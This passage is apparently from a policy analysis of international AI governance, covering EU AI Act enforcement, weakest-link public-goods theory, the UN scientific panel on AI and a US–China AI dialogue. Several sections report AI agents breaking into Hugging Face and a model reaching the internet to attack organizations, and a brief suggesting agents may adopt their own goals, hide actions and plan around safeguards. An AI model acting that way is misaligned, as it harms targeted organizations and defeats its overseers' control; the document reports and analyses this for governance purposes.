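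The EU's AI Act divides the burden of proof between the developer and the European Commission. The developer has to assess the risks and keep the evidence, but does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Bremmer and Suleyman's precautionary principle would instead require the developer to resolve a serious doubt about safety.

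In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This suits a young field in which both sides are still learning what a good risk assessment looks like. It also means that a developer's first answer to a safety concern may stay private.

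The first serious test came from accidents during the companies' own research. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

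The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. The dispute exposes a weakness in the Act as a precautionary law, because precaution has to begin before release, when the Act's reach is least certain.

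### Why the weakest participant matters

Bremmer and Suleyman based the principle of impermeability on a contrast with climate change. Climate change depends on total emissions, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's neglect. AI safety, they argued, depends on the least careful developer. Even if 19 developers guard their models perfectly, everyone is still at risk if a twentieth releases one that can design a pandemic virus.

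The economist Jack Hirshleifer had worked out the general theory in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He distinguished three ways individual efforts combine to produce public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. The amount produced depends on the total of all contributions under the summation rule, on the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and on the largest under the best-shot rule. The economist Scott Barrett gave examples in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for the research institute Resources for the Future. Cutting emissions follows the summation rule. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, because a single country could do it for everyone.

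Barrett's weakest-link example is smallpox. The last naturally spreading case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease would still exist. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted the world could eradicate smallpox if it had to start again today.

A weakest-link system needs extremely reliable participants. Suppose that 20 developers each have a 98 percent chance of complying with a safety rule in a given year, and that their lapses are unrelated. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one developer breaks the rule that year. With 100 developers, the chance of full compliance falls to 13 percent. For a group of 20 to have a 95 percent chance of a year without a breach, each developer would have to be about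 99.7 percent reliable.

The assumption that lapses are unrelated is probably too simple. If competition drives several developers to take the same shortcut in the same year, breaches will cluster, leaving more years with none. The calculation also leaves out any safeguards that apply after a breach. If inspectors caught nine out of ten breaches before they did harm, the chance of a year without a harmful breach would rise from 67 to 96 percent. Raising each developer's compliance from 98 to 99 percent would raise it only to 82 percent. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to look for breaches than to pursue perfect compliance.

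Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link structure, which Bremmer and Suleyman treated as a reason for alarm, makes cooperation easier in one respect. When the result depends on the smallest contribution, a contributor who slacks lowers it for everyone, itself included, so each is less tempted to leave the work to others than when the total counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on volunteers, and the results strongly supported the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule.

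This helps only if every participant values the good enough. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Hal Varian, models people who each weigh the value of a reliable computer system against the burden of their own effort. Nobody makes more effort than the least careful member, because the extra would be wasted. The member who gains least relative to that burden therefore sets the level for everyone. When the burden differs between members, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows.

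AI developers fit this model well. A company that skips a safety test may reach the market months before its rivals, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. Somalia had nothing comparable to gain by keeping smallpox. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on weakest links and on "mutual restraint", or agreements about what states ought not to do. AI safety combines the two problems, because one defector can ruin the result and can profit from defecting.

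Varian's solution was a legal standard of care. If the system fails, a participant that met the standard owes nothing, and one that fell short pays for the others' losses. If the standard is set at the right level, each participant has good reason to meet it as long as the others do. Bremmer and Suleyman's "reasonable threshold" could work the same way if every developer knew what it was. But liability does little to deter a company that could never cover the damage from a catastrophe, or an anonymous person who alters an open-weight model. In those cases a regulator has to prevent the breach.

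Many harms from AI do not follow the weakest-link rule. Misinformation and job losses add up, so a country that acts alone can still reduce them. Some defenses are closer to the best-shot rule, since a vaccine from one laboratory could protect people everywhere. Bremmer and Suleyman went too far when they wrote that there is little use in regulating AI in some countries if others leave it unregulated. A regime without gaps would be extremely expensive to build and run, and worth attempting only for the few capabilities where a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

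### Where the principles collide

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a regime that countries could join easily but would find hard to leave. These aims conflict if the duties are strict, because a government will hesitate to join if it knows it can't easily leave. Barrett wrote that a climate treaty has to attract wide participation, make its members comply and require deep enough cuts. By his account, the Kyoto Protocol failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, and China joined without having to cut its emissions. Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30 percent and had no incentive to comply. Even perfect compliance would have left global emissions rising.

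An AI treaty could fail in the same way, because the countries that most needed to join might refuse strict duties. One World Trust said planners should not forget the governments of Russia and North Korea. Neither is likely to welcome foreign inspectors.

Access to a large market can ease the problem. A company that refuses to comply with the EU AI Act risks losing its European customers, so the EU can put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic without a treaty with their home country. It has little leverage over a developer that has no customers in Europe.

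Agility also conflicts with legal certainty. In the F&D article, Bremmer and Suleyman complained that policymakers prize stability and predictability over flexibility. But a developer that has to prove its model safe needs to know the test before spending a year on training. Varian's standard of care also needs to be predictable, because developers can't work toward a standard that keeps changing.

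The EU has already both relaxed and tightened its AI rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same package banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Agility can be useful when a new harm appears, as the ban shows, but it can also discourage early compliance. Companies that had prepared for the original high-risk deadline spent money earlier than they had to, and may wait longer next time. A legislature can limit this problem by fixing the basic duty in law and letting regulators revise the technical tests on a published schedule.

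Frequent revision also makes it harder to avoid gaps. If 20 countries update their rules on their own schedules, some will always be behind, and a developer can move its riskiest work to one of them. The countries could agree to change their rules on the same day, but then they would all have to wait for the slowest government.

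## Setting up the scientific panel

Bremmer and Suleyman have come closer to getting the scientific panel than either of the other two bodies they proposed. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and by December 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and a brief on loss of control. The essay modeled its proposed panel on the IPCC, but the UN panel works quite differently, mostly because of choices that anyone designing such a body would have to make.

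### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses climate research published by other scientists and does none of its own. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a meeting of experts drafts an outline before a report is written, and the member governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of senior scientists chooses among the nominees.

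The authors write a first draft and invite comments from outside experts, who volunteer. They then write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers, and both experts and governments comment. At least two review editors per chapter make sure that the authors consider every comment. The IPCC eventually publishes all the comments and the authors' replies.

Finally, the governments meet to approve the summary line by line, which usually takes a week. They also "accept" the full report, but without going through its text (IPCC, 2024). The authors attend the approval session to make sure that any change to the summary agrees with the full report.

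De Pryck observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022 and describes in *Governmental Approval* what happens to a disputed sentence. Delegates object in the main hall, and the report's authors suggest other wording. If that fails, those who disagree form a "huddle" at the back of the room or, when there are many of them, a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments that still disagree can have their dissent noted in a footnote or the meeting record, or they can agree to delete the sentence.

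### From the essay to a UN resolution

In October 2023, two months after the essay appeared, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI panel modeled on the IPCC. That month Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI that included Bremmer. The first recommendation in the body's final report, in September 2024, was for a group of scientific experts modeled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Because Bremmer worked on both the essay and the report, the recommendation is not independent support for the essay.

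A few days later, governments agreed to create a panel as part of a wider agreement called the Global Digital Compact. They then spent most of a year negotiating over who would control it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a May 2025 draft that included a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly. The plenary would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. It would also have elected half of the 20-person committee that would appoint the panel's members.

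The next UN General Assembly draft, in June, dropped the plenary and the committee. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would propose the members and the Assembly would appoint them, and candidates were only encouraged to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly's final text, resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), requires disclosure and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

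Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Rich countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Both sides wanted to limit UN agencies to logistical support, because the agencies compete for mandates and money and sometimes give self-serving advice.

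The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

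The United States had let the resolution pass, but it demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and voted against them. The General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026, with Paraguay the only other country opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

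The panel can't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, so governments would not be ceding authority to it. But the American vote matters, because most of the leading developers are American and a panel that their government rejects will find it harder to get their cooperation.

### Government approval or independence

Approval gives the IPCC's conclusions political weight. De Pryck writes that governments are generally expected not to question an approved summary in other international talks, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. She considers approval a main reason policymakers see the IPCC as legitimate.

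They lose content as a result. In 2014, governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both were relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Governments also nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another report that year, but kept it after its authors threatened to resign.

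Approval also binds governments less than it seems to. In 2018 the Trump administration approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a motion to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

The UN panel, by contrast, publishes its findings without approval from governments or the UN. Its members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They decide by what the panel's preliminary report calls "broad consensus" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which means that no member has to endorse every point.

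Keeping governments out doesn't remove the pressure to compromise, because scientists can water down a text themselves. At the United Nations launch of the report, Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Bengio also chairs a project that takes a middle course. Governments at Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety commissioned a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the authors had full discretion over the content.

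| | IPCC | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Member governments | UN General Assembly | Governments at the 2023 summit |
| Authors | Scientists chosen by a bureau from nominees | 40 members appointed for three years | Over 100 experts led by a chair |
| Governments' role in the text | Set the outline, comment on drafts and approve the summary | None | Nominate advisers, who have no veto |
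| Interval | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

Independence is the better choice for an AI panel. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries by consensus, and a government that thinks the UN panel should not exist could have used the same procedure to hold up the panel's report sentence by sentence. But the panel could still take comments from governments on its drafts and publish its replies, as the IPCC does. This would let governments correct mistakes about their own countries and make it harder for them to claim later that they weren't consulted.

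The panel also depends on governments for funding. Resolution 79/325 provides no new budget. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encourages donations, which must be made public. As of July 2026, the donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organization. With so few donors, losing one could hurt the panel.

### How often to report

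Oweke gives the length of an assessment cycle as six to seven years for the IPCC and three years for its counterpart on biodiversity. The UN panel reports every year. It cites a study, by the research group METR, of how long a software task can be before AI systems fail at it, measured by the time a human expert would need. The study found that this length doubles every four to seven months. (Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) turned this into a doubling of AI's "task complexity", which is a broader claim.)

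At that pace, AI would go through 10 to 18 doublings in a six-year cycle and about two to three in a one-year cycle. If AI could manage one-hour tasks on the day a report came out, a year later it could manage tasks of about three to eight hours. After six years, it could manage tasks of about 1,000 hours at the slower rate, or half a year of full-time work, and about 262,000 hours at the faster rate, or more than a century of full-time work. The trend covers only certain software tasks and may not last, so these figures are not a forecast. But they do show that a report on the IPCC's schedule would stop being a useful guide to current systems long before the next one came out.

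A long cycle also gives governments more to argue about. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), governments at a 2025 IPCC meeting again failed to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports and settled for a stopgap that let work continue in 2026.

The UN panel worked too quickly. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July. Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half. They plan to consult outside experts more widely now that it is out, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of review before publication. The UN report has small errors that a reviewer would have caught. It describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous", and its bibliography lists the International AI Safety Report twice under different numbers.

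A six-week comment period would not have made the report out of date, since it would take about a third of a doubling time even at the fastest pace in the study. The panel could reserve its faster procedure for thematic briefs, which it may issue whenever it thinks them necessary. These briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke notes, but they let the panel warn of a danger that emerges just after a report comes out, without waiting a year.

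### What the panel may study

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to the non-military domain. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The limit probably made it easier for governments to agree on the resolution, but it creates a problem for Bremmer and Suleyman's scheme, in which the panel's reports could inform talks between Washington and Beijing. Those two governments fear each other's military use of AI, which the panel cannot report on. It can study civilian systems that have military uses, such as agents that find flaws in software, but not how armies use them.

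The panel's civilian scope is very wide, and its preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to agriculture, jobs, elections and child safety. This breadth gives developing countries a reason to care about the panel. When the Assembly appointed the members, China's delegate urged them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a core issue. But the panel's 40 part-time experts can't examine seven areas as thoroughly as the hundred experts behind the International AI Safety Report can examine one.

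The panel also has to work from existing research. It has no right to enter a laboratory or test a model, so it falls well short of the inspectorate that Suleyman described on television in 2023. The panel itself pointed out that companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. A panel that reviews published research will have the same gaps in its knowledge. To see more, it would need agreements with developers or with the national institutes that test models.

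Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their panel to consider technical policy options as well. The UN panel has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A journalist at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, given that the US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then let it restore them. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

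The panel has not kept strictly to this rule. In its report, it says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they are recommendations, and an American official worried about UN overreach would notice the second. The panel would do better to set out several options with the evidence for each, which is closer to what the essay proposed.

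### Members from industry

By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. During the negotiations, governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies, because industry pays for much AI research and has less interest in studying AI's effects on society. Oweke adds that some of these members' employers have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavorable findings.

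Excluding industry altogether would deprive the panel of expertise. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the panel's report, and they employ some of the people who understand those models best. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but the panel works by consensus, so a few persistent objectors can weaken a sentence that the majority would have kept unchanged.

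The resolution requires members to declare their interests but doesn't specify what should happen next. For instance, it doesn't require members to stay out of discussions about their employers' products. Conflicts can also come from ties to a state. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank.

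Oweke's broader criticism is that the resolution doesn't explain how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart leave such rules to a plenary of all their member states, which decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to prepare and approve reports. The AI negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. When the panel's members were appointed, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to make these procedures public.

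The panel could easily fill this gap without giving governments control. It could publish its members' declarations of interest and bar anyone with a financial stake in a company from drafting passages about that company. It could also record dissent, as the IPCC does, so that readers can tell whether a mildly worded sentence reflects weak evidence or hard negotiation.

### The July report and its definition of AI

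The preliminary report's main warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Models now do so well on many tests that the results can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

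The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It said governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to decide well but may get it too late to act. This reasoning is close to Bremmer and Suleyman's case for precaution, although the panel did not draw their conclusion.

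It also documented how concentrated the industry is. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent. The UN's trade and development agency counts 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

The most useful parts of the report may be those that a panel from fewer countries would have missed. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Findings on AI's effect on jobs also differ by country. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect. A government that relied on either result alone could easily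 get its policy wrong.

The panel acknowledged that it could not say whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to economy-wide growth, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. The second uncertainty matters more for this proposal, because pandemics are one of the main dangers that would justify strict international controls.

The panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel. The two reports agree on safety partly because one draws on the other, so a policymaker should not count them as separate findings.

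In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the report's definition of AI and compares it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, but the EU's AI Act brought back "designed to operate". The UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience, and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that this hides the people responsible for AI, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. He attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with AI systems that act in ways their designers did not expect.

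The criticism of the definition is fair, but the rest of the report does not support the charge that the panel erases human responsibility. The report says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI's persuasiveness is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio acknowledges that one passage traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. At the launch, Bengio said that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change. Still, legislators are more likely to copy a definition than a paragraph from the middle of a report, and a law that makes developers liable has to mention them. An open review would have produced a written answer to Salvaggio's objection before publication.

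### The September brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief, on loss of control, came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel uses the term to mean that people can't dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long thought that this would require a system with a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. According to the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), all three came together in a real system that summer.

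The panel offered two explanations for the incident. The milder one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better security may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand a safeguard and plan around it.

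One incident cannot show how common such behavior is, and this one ended without a lasting loss of control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to take the uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable. It based the more serious reading on both the incident and other research. It noted that incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of protection have reduced risk in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that the same methods may not be enough for more capable agents.

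The brief shows what a standing panel can do that a yearly report can't. The panel released it in an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it when they gathered in New York. The timing was probably worth the loss of polish, but a brief that suggests AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" would have benefited from outside reviewers. In the UN, that phrase refers to the Security Council's work, and the panel is supposed to cover only civilian AI.

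### Where the findings go

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI. The panel presents its yearly report there. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments had only five days to read the report beforehand.

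The panel may not recommend policy. Ressa told journalists that it leaves the prescribing to the Dialogue, "where the states sit at the table". But the Dialogue has very little power to prescribe anything, because it is not a regulatory body and its main product is a summary by its co-chairs. The May 2025 draft of the resolution called for consultations, in years when the Dialogue met in New York, on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations on "common understandings".

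The IPCC's findings go to the UN climate negotiations, where governments have treaty commitments to discuss, although De Pryck notes that they often struggle to agree on what to do with the findings. AI has no such treaty, but the Dialogue's co-chairs could still ask each government to state in writing which of the panel's findings it accepts and what it intends to do about them. That would give governments some of the ownership they lack because the panel doesn't need their approval for its findings, and no country could use the process to delay a report.

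The next chance to change the arrangements comes in 2027. The panel's second annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York that May, according to the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact during the session that begins in September, and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The members' appointments run until February 2029, so the rules they work under could change halfway through.

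## Opening a US–China channel

Bremmer and Suleyman considered the US–China relationship the most important one in AI. In *The AI power paradox* they warned that an uncontrolled race between the two countries could end all hope of an international consensus. They thought both governments might want to slow the spread of systems powerful enough to threaten the authority of states. They also wanted guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", and suggested monitoring chips and data centers with methods from arms control.

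By December 2026 the two governments had started a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to inspect anything, and no third party had a role.

### Borrowing from arms control

It is odd that Bremmer and Suleyman ask for arms-control methods after dismissing the nuclear comparison earlier in the same essay. The best defense of their position is that the comparison still holds for hardware, which inspectors can count, even though it fails for models, which anyone can copy.

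This reply is stronger if the inspections are meant to slow a race than if they are meant to stop proliferation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union pursued these goals in separate nuclear agreements. They limited their own arsenals in the missile treaties that began in 1972, and they joined other governments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to try to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted one regime to do both for AI, but monitoring hardware would do much more to slow a race, because a government needs an enormous data center to train a better model than its rival's. A criminal can misuse an existing model with a copy of it and enough chips to run it.

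Rough figures show how much more power it takes to train a large model than to run one. A site training a model on 50,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts with cooling included, would use 70 megawatts, about as much as 58,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide. A finished model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, fills 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold it, and 16 would leave enough spare memory to run it. Those 16 chips would use about as much power as 19 homes.

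Hardware still matters after training, but mainly when someone uses a model on a very large scale. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved 700 OpenAI agents. If 16 chips could run 50 agents at once (an invented figure), 700 agents would need 224 chips and a million would need 320,000. Inspectors would almost certainly miss 224 chips, though they could hope to notice 320,000.

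A limit based on chip counts would also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 50,000 chips today would take fewer than 2,000 in three years. Developers can reduce computation further through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless.

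Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and inspectors can't tell which from a count. They would need records of what the chips had computed, which companies would guard as trade secrets and armies would guard even more closely.

The request for a third-party inspector has little precedent between superpowers. Washington and Moscow verified their missile treaties themselves, with satellites and later with inspectors sent to each other's bases. The IAEA mostly inspected countries that had no nuclear weapons. A neutral inspector could still be valuable for AI, because it could report whether a data center was within the agreed limit without giving a rival the details. But both governments would have to trust its staff and its computers.

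The US government already treats chips as a chokepoint, but uses them to hold China back. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license. He said there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

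These controls make joint monitoring harder to negotiate. China would have to report its chips to the government trying to limit them, and a cap on both countries could make China's current disadvantage permanent. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will become a less reliable guide to how many it has, so the longer the two countries wait, the more any count will depend on Chinese cooperation.

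### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. The meeting went badly, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted toward politics and trade.

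That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the affirmation was not a formal agreement, and that neither president made his country's restraint depend on the other's. Nobody could have verified compliance, since no government would let a rival examine its nuclear command system. The affirmation more plausibly stated what both presidents already intended.

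The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and shared it with selected organizations so that they could repair their systems. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had reason to worry about an American model it could not use or test.

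President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is close to what Bremmer and Suleyman hoped for. The Chinese announcement included no agenda. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

On 20 September Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the AI talks that month the first dialogue on the subject and said they took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the AI talks under the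 trade consultations involves senior officials who meet often, but it also makes it easier for either side to use AI safety and tariffs as bargaining chips for each other.

Trump's public statements did not match his Treasury Secretary's diplomacy. On 24 September, hours before appearing with Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

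Two days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two positions are compatible if the incident channel doesn't count as governing AI, since it obliges governments to share information without limiting what anyone may build.

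### What the November meeting produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent described Washington's goals for the next round of talks. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

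The presidents met there on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm products and Iran, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he told the summit that he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress the technology.

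Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. But within one interview his wording changed from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and then to launching a "major military operation". A ship's defense system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break a rule about any military decision, but not one about launching major operations.

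The Chinese account is even vaguer. In the official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Beijing may well accept Bessent's version, which would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other weapons. Until it confirms this in public, other governments should treat the reported agreement as the American account of a conversation.

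Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the exchange they planned for November. If so, that exchange produced a shared sentiment about human control but no published result on testing or the incident channel.

| Subject | What Bremmer and Suleyman wanted in 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
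| Non-state actors | Joint efforts to slow the spread of dangerous systems | A stated American aim for the talks, with no joint measures announced |
| Warning | No alert line in the essay | Agreed in principle, with the details undefined |
| Shared testing practice | Joint safety limits in open-source models | On the American agenda for the dialogue, with no published result |
| Verification | Monitoring of chips and data centers | None |
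| Third-party policing | A third party to propose and police guardrails | None |
| Company participation | Companies at summits and among the signatories | No announced role in the dialogue or the channel |

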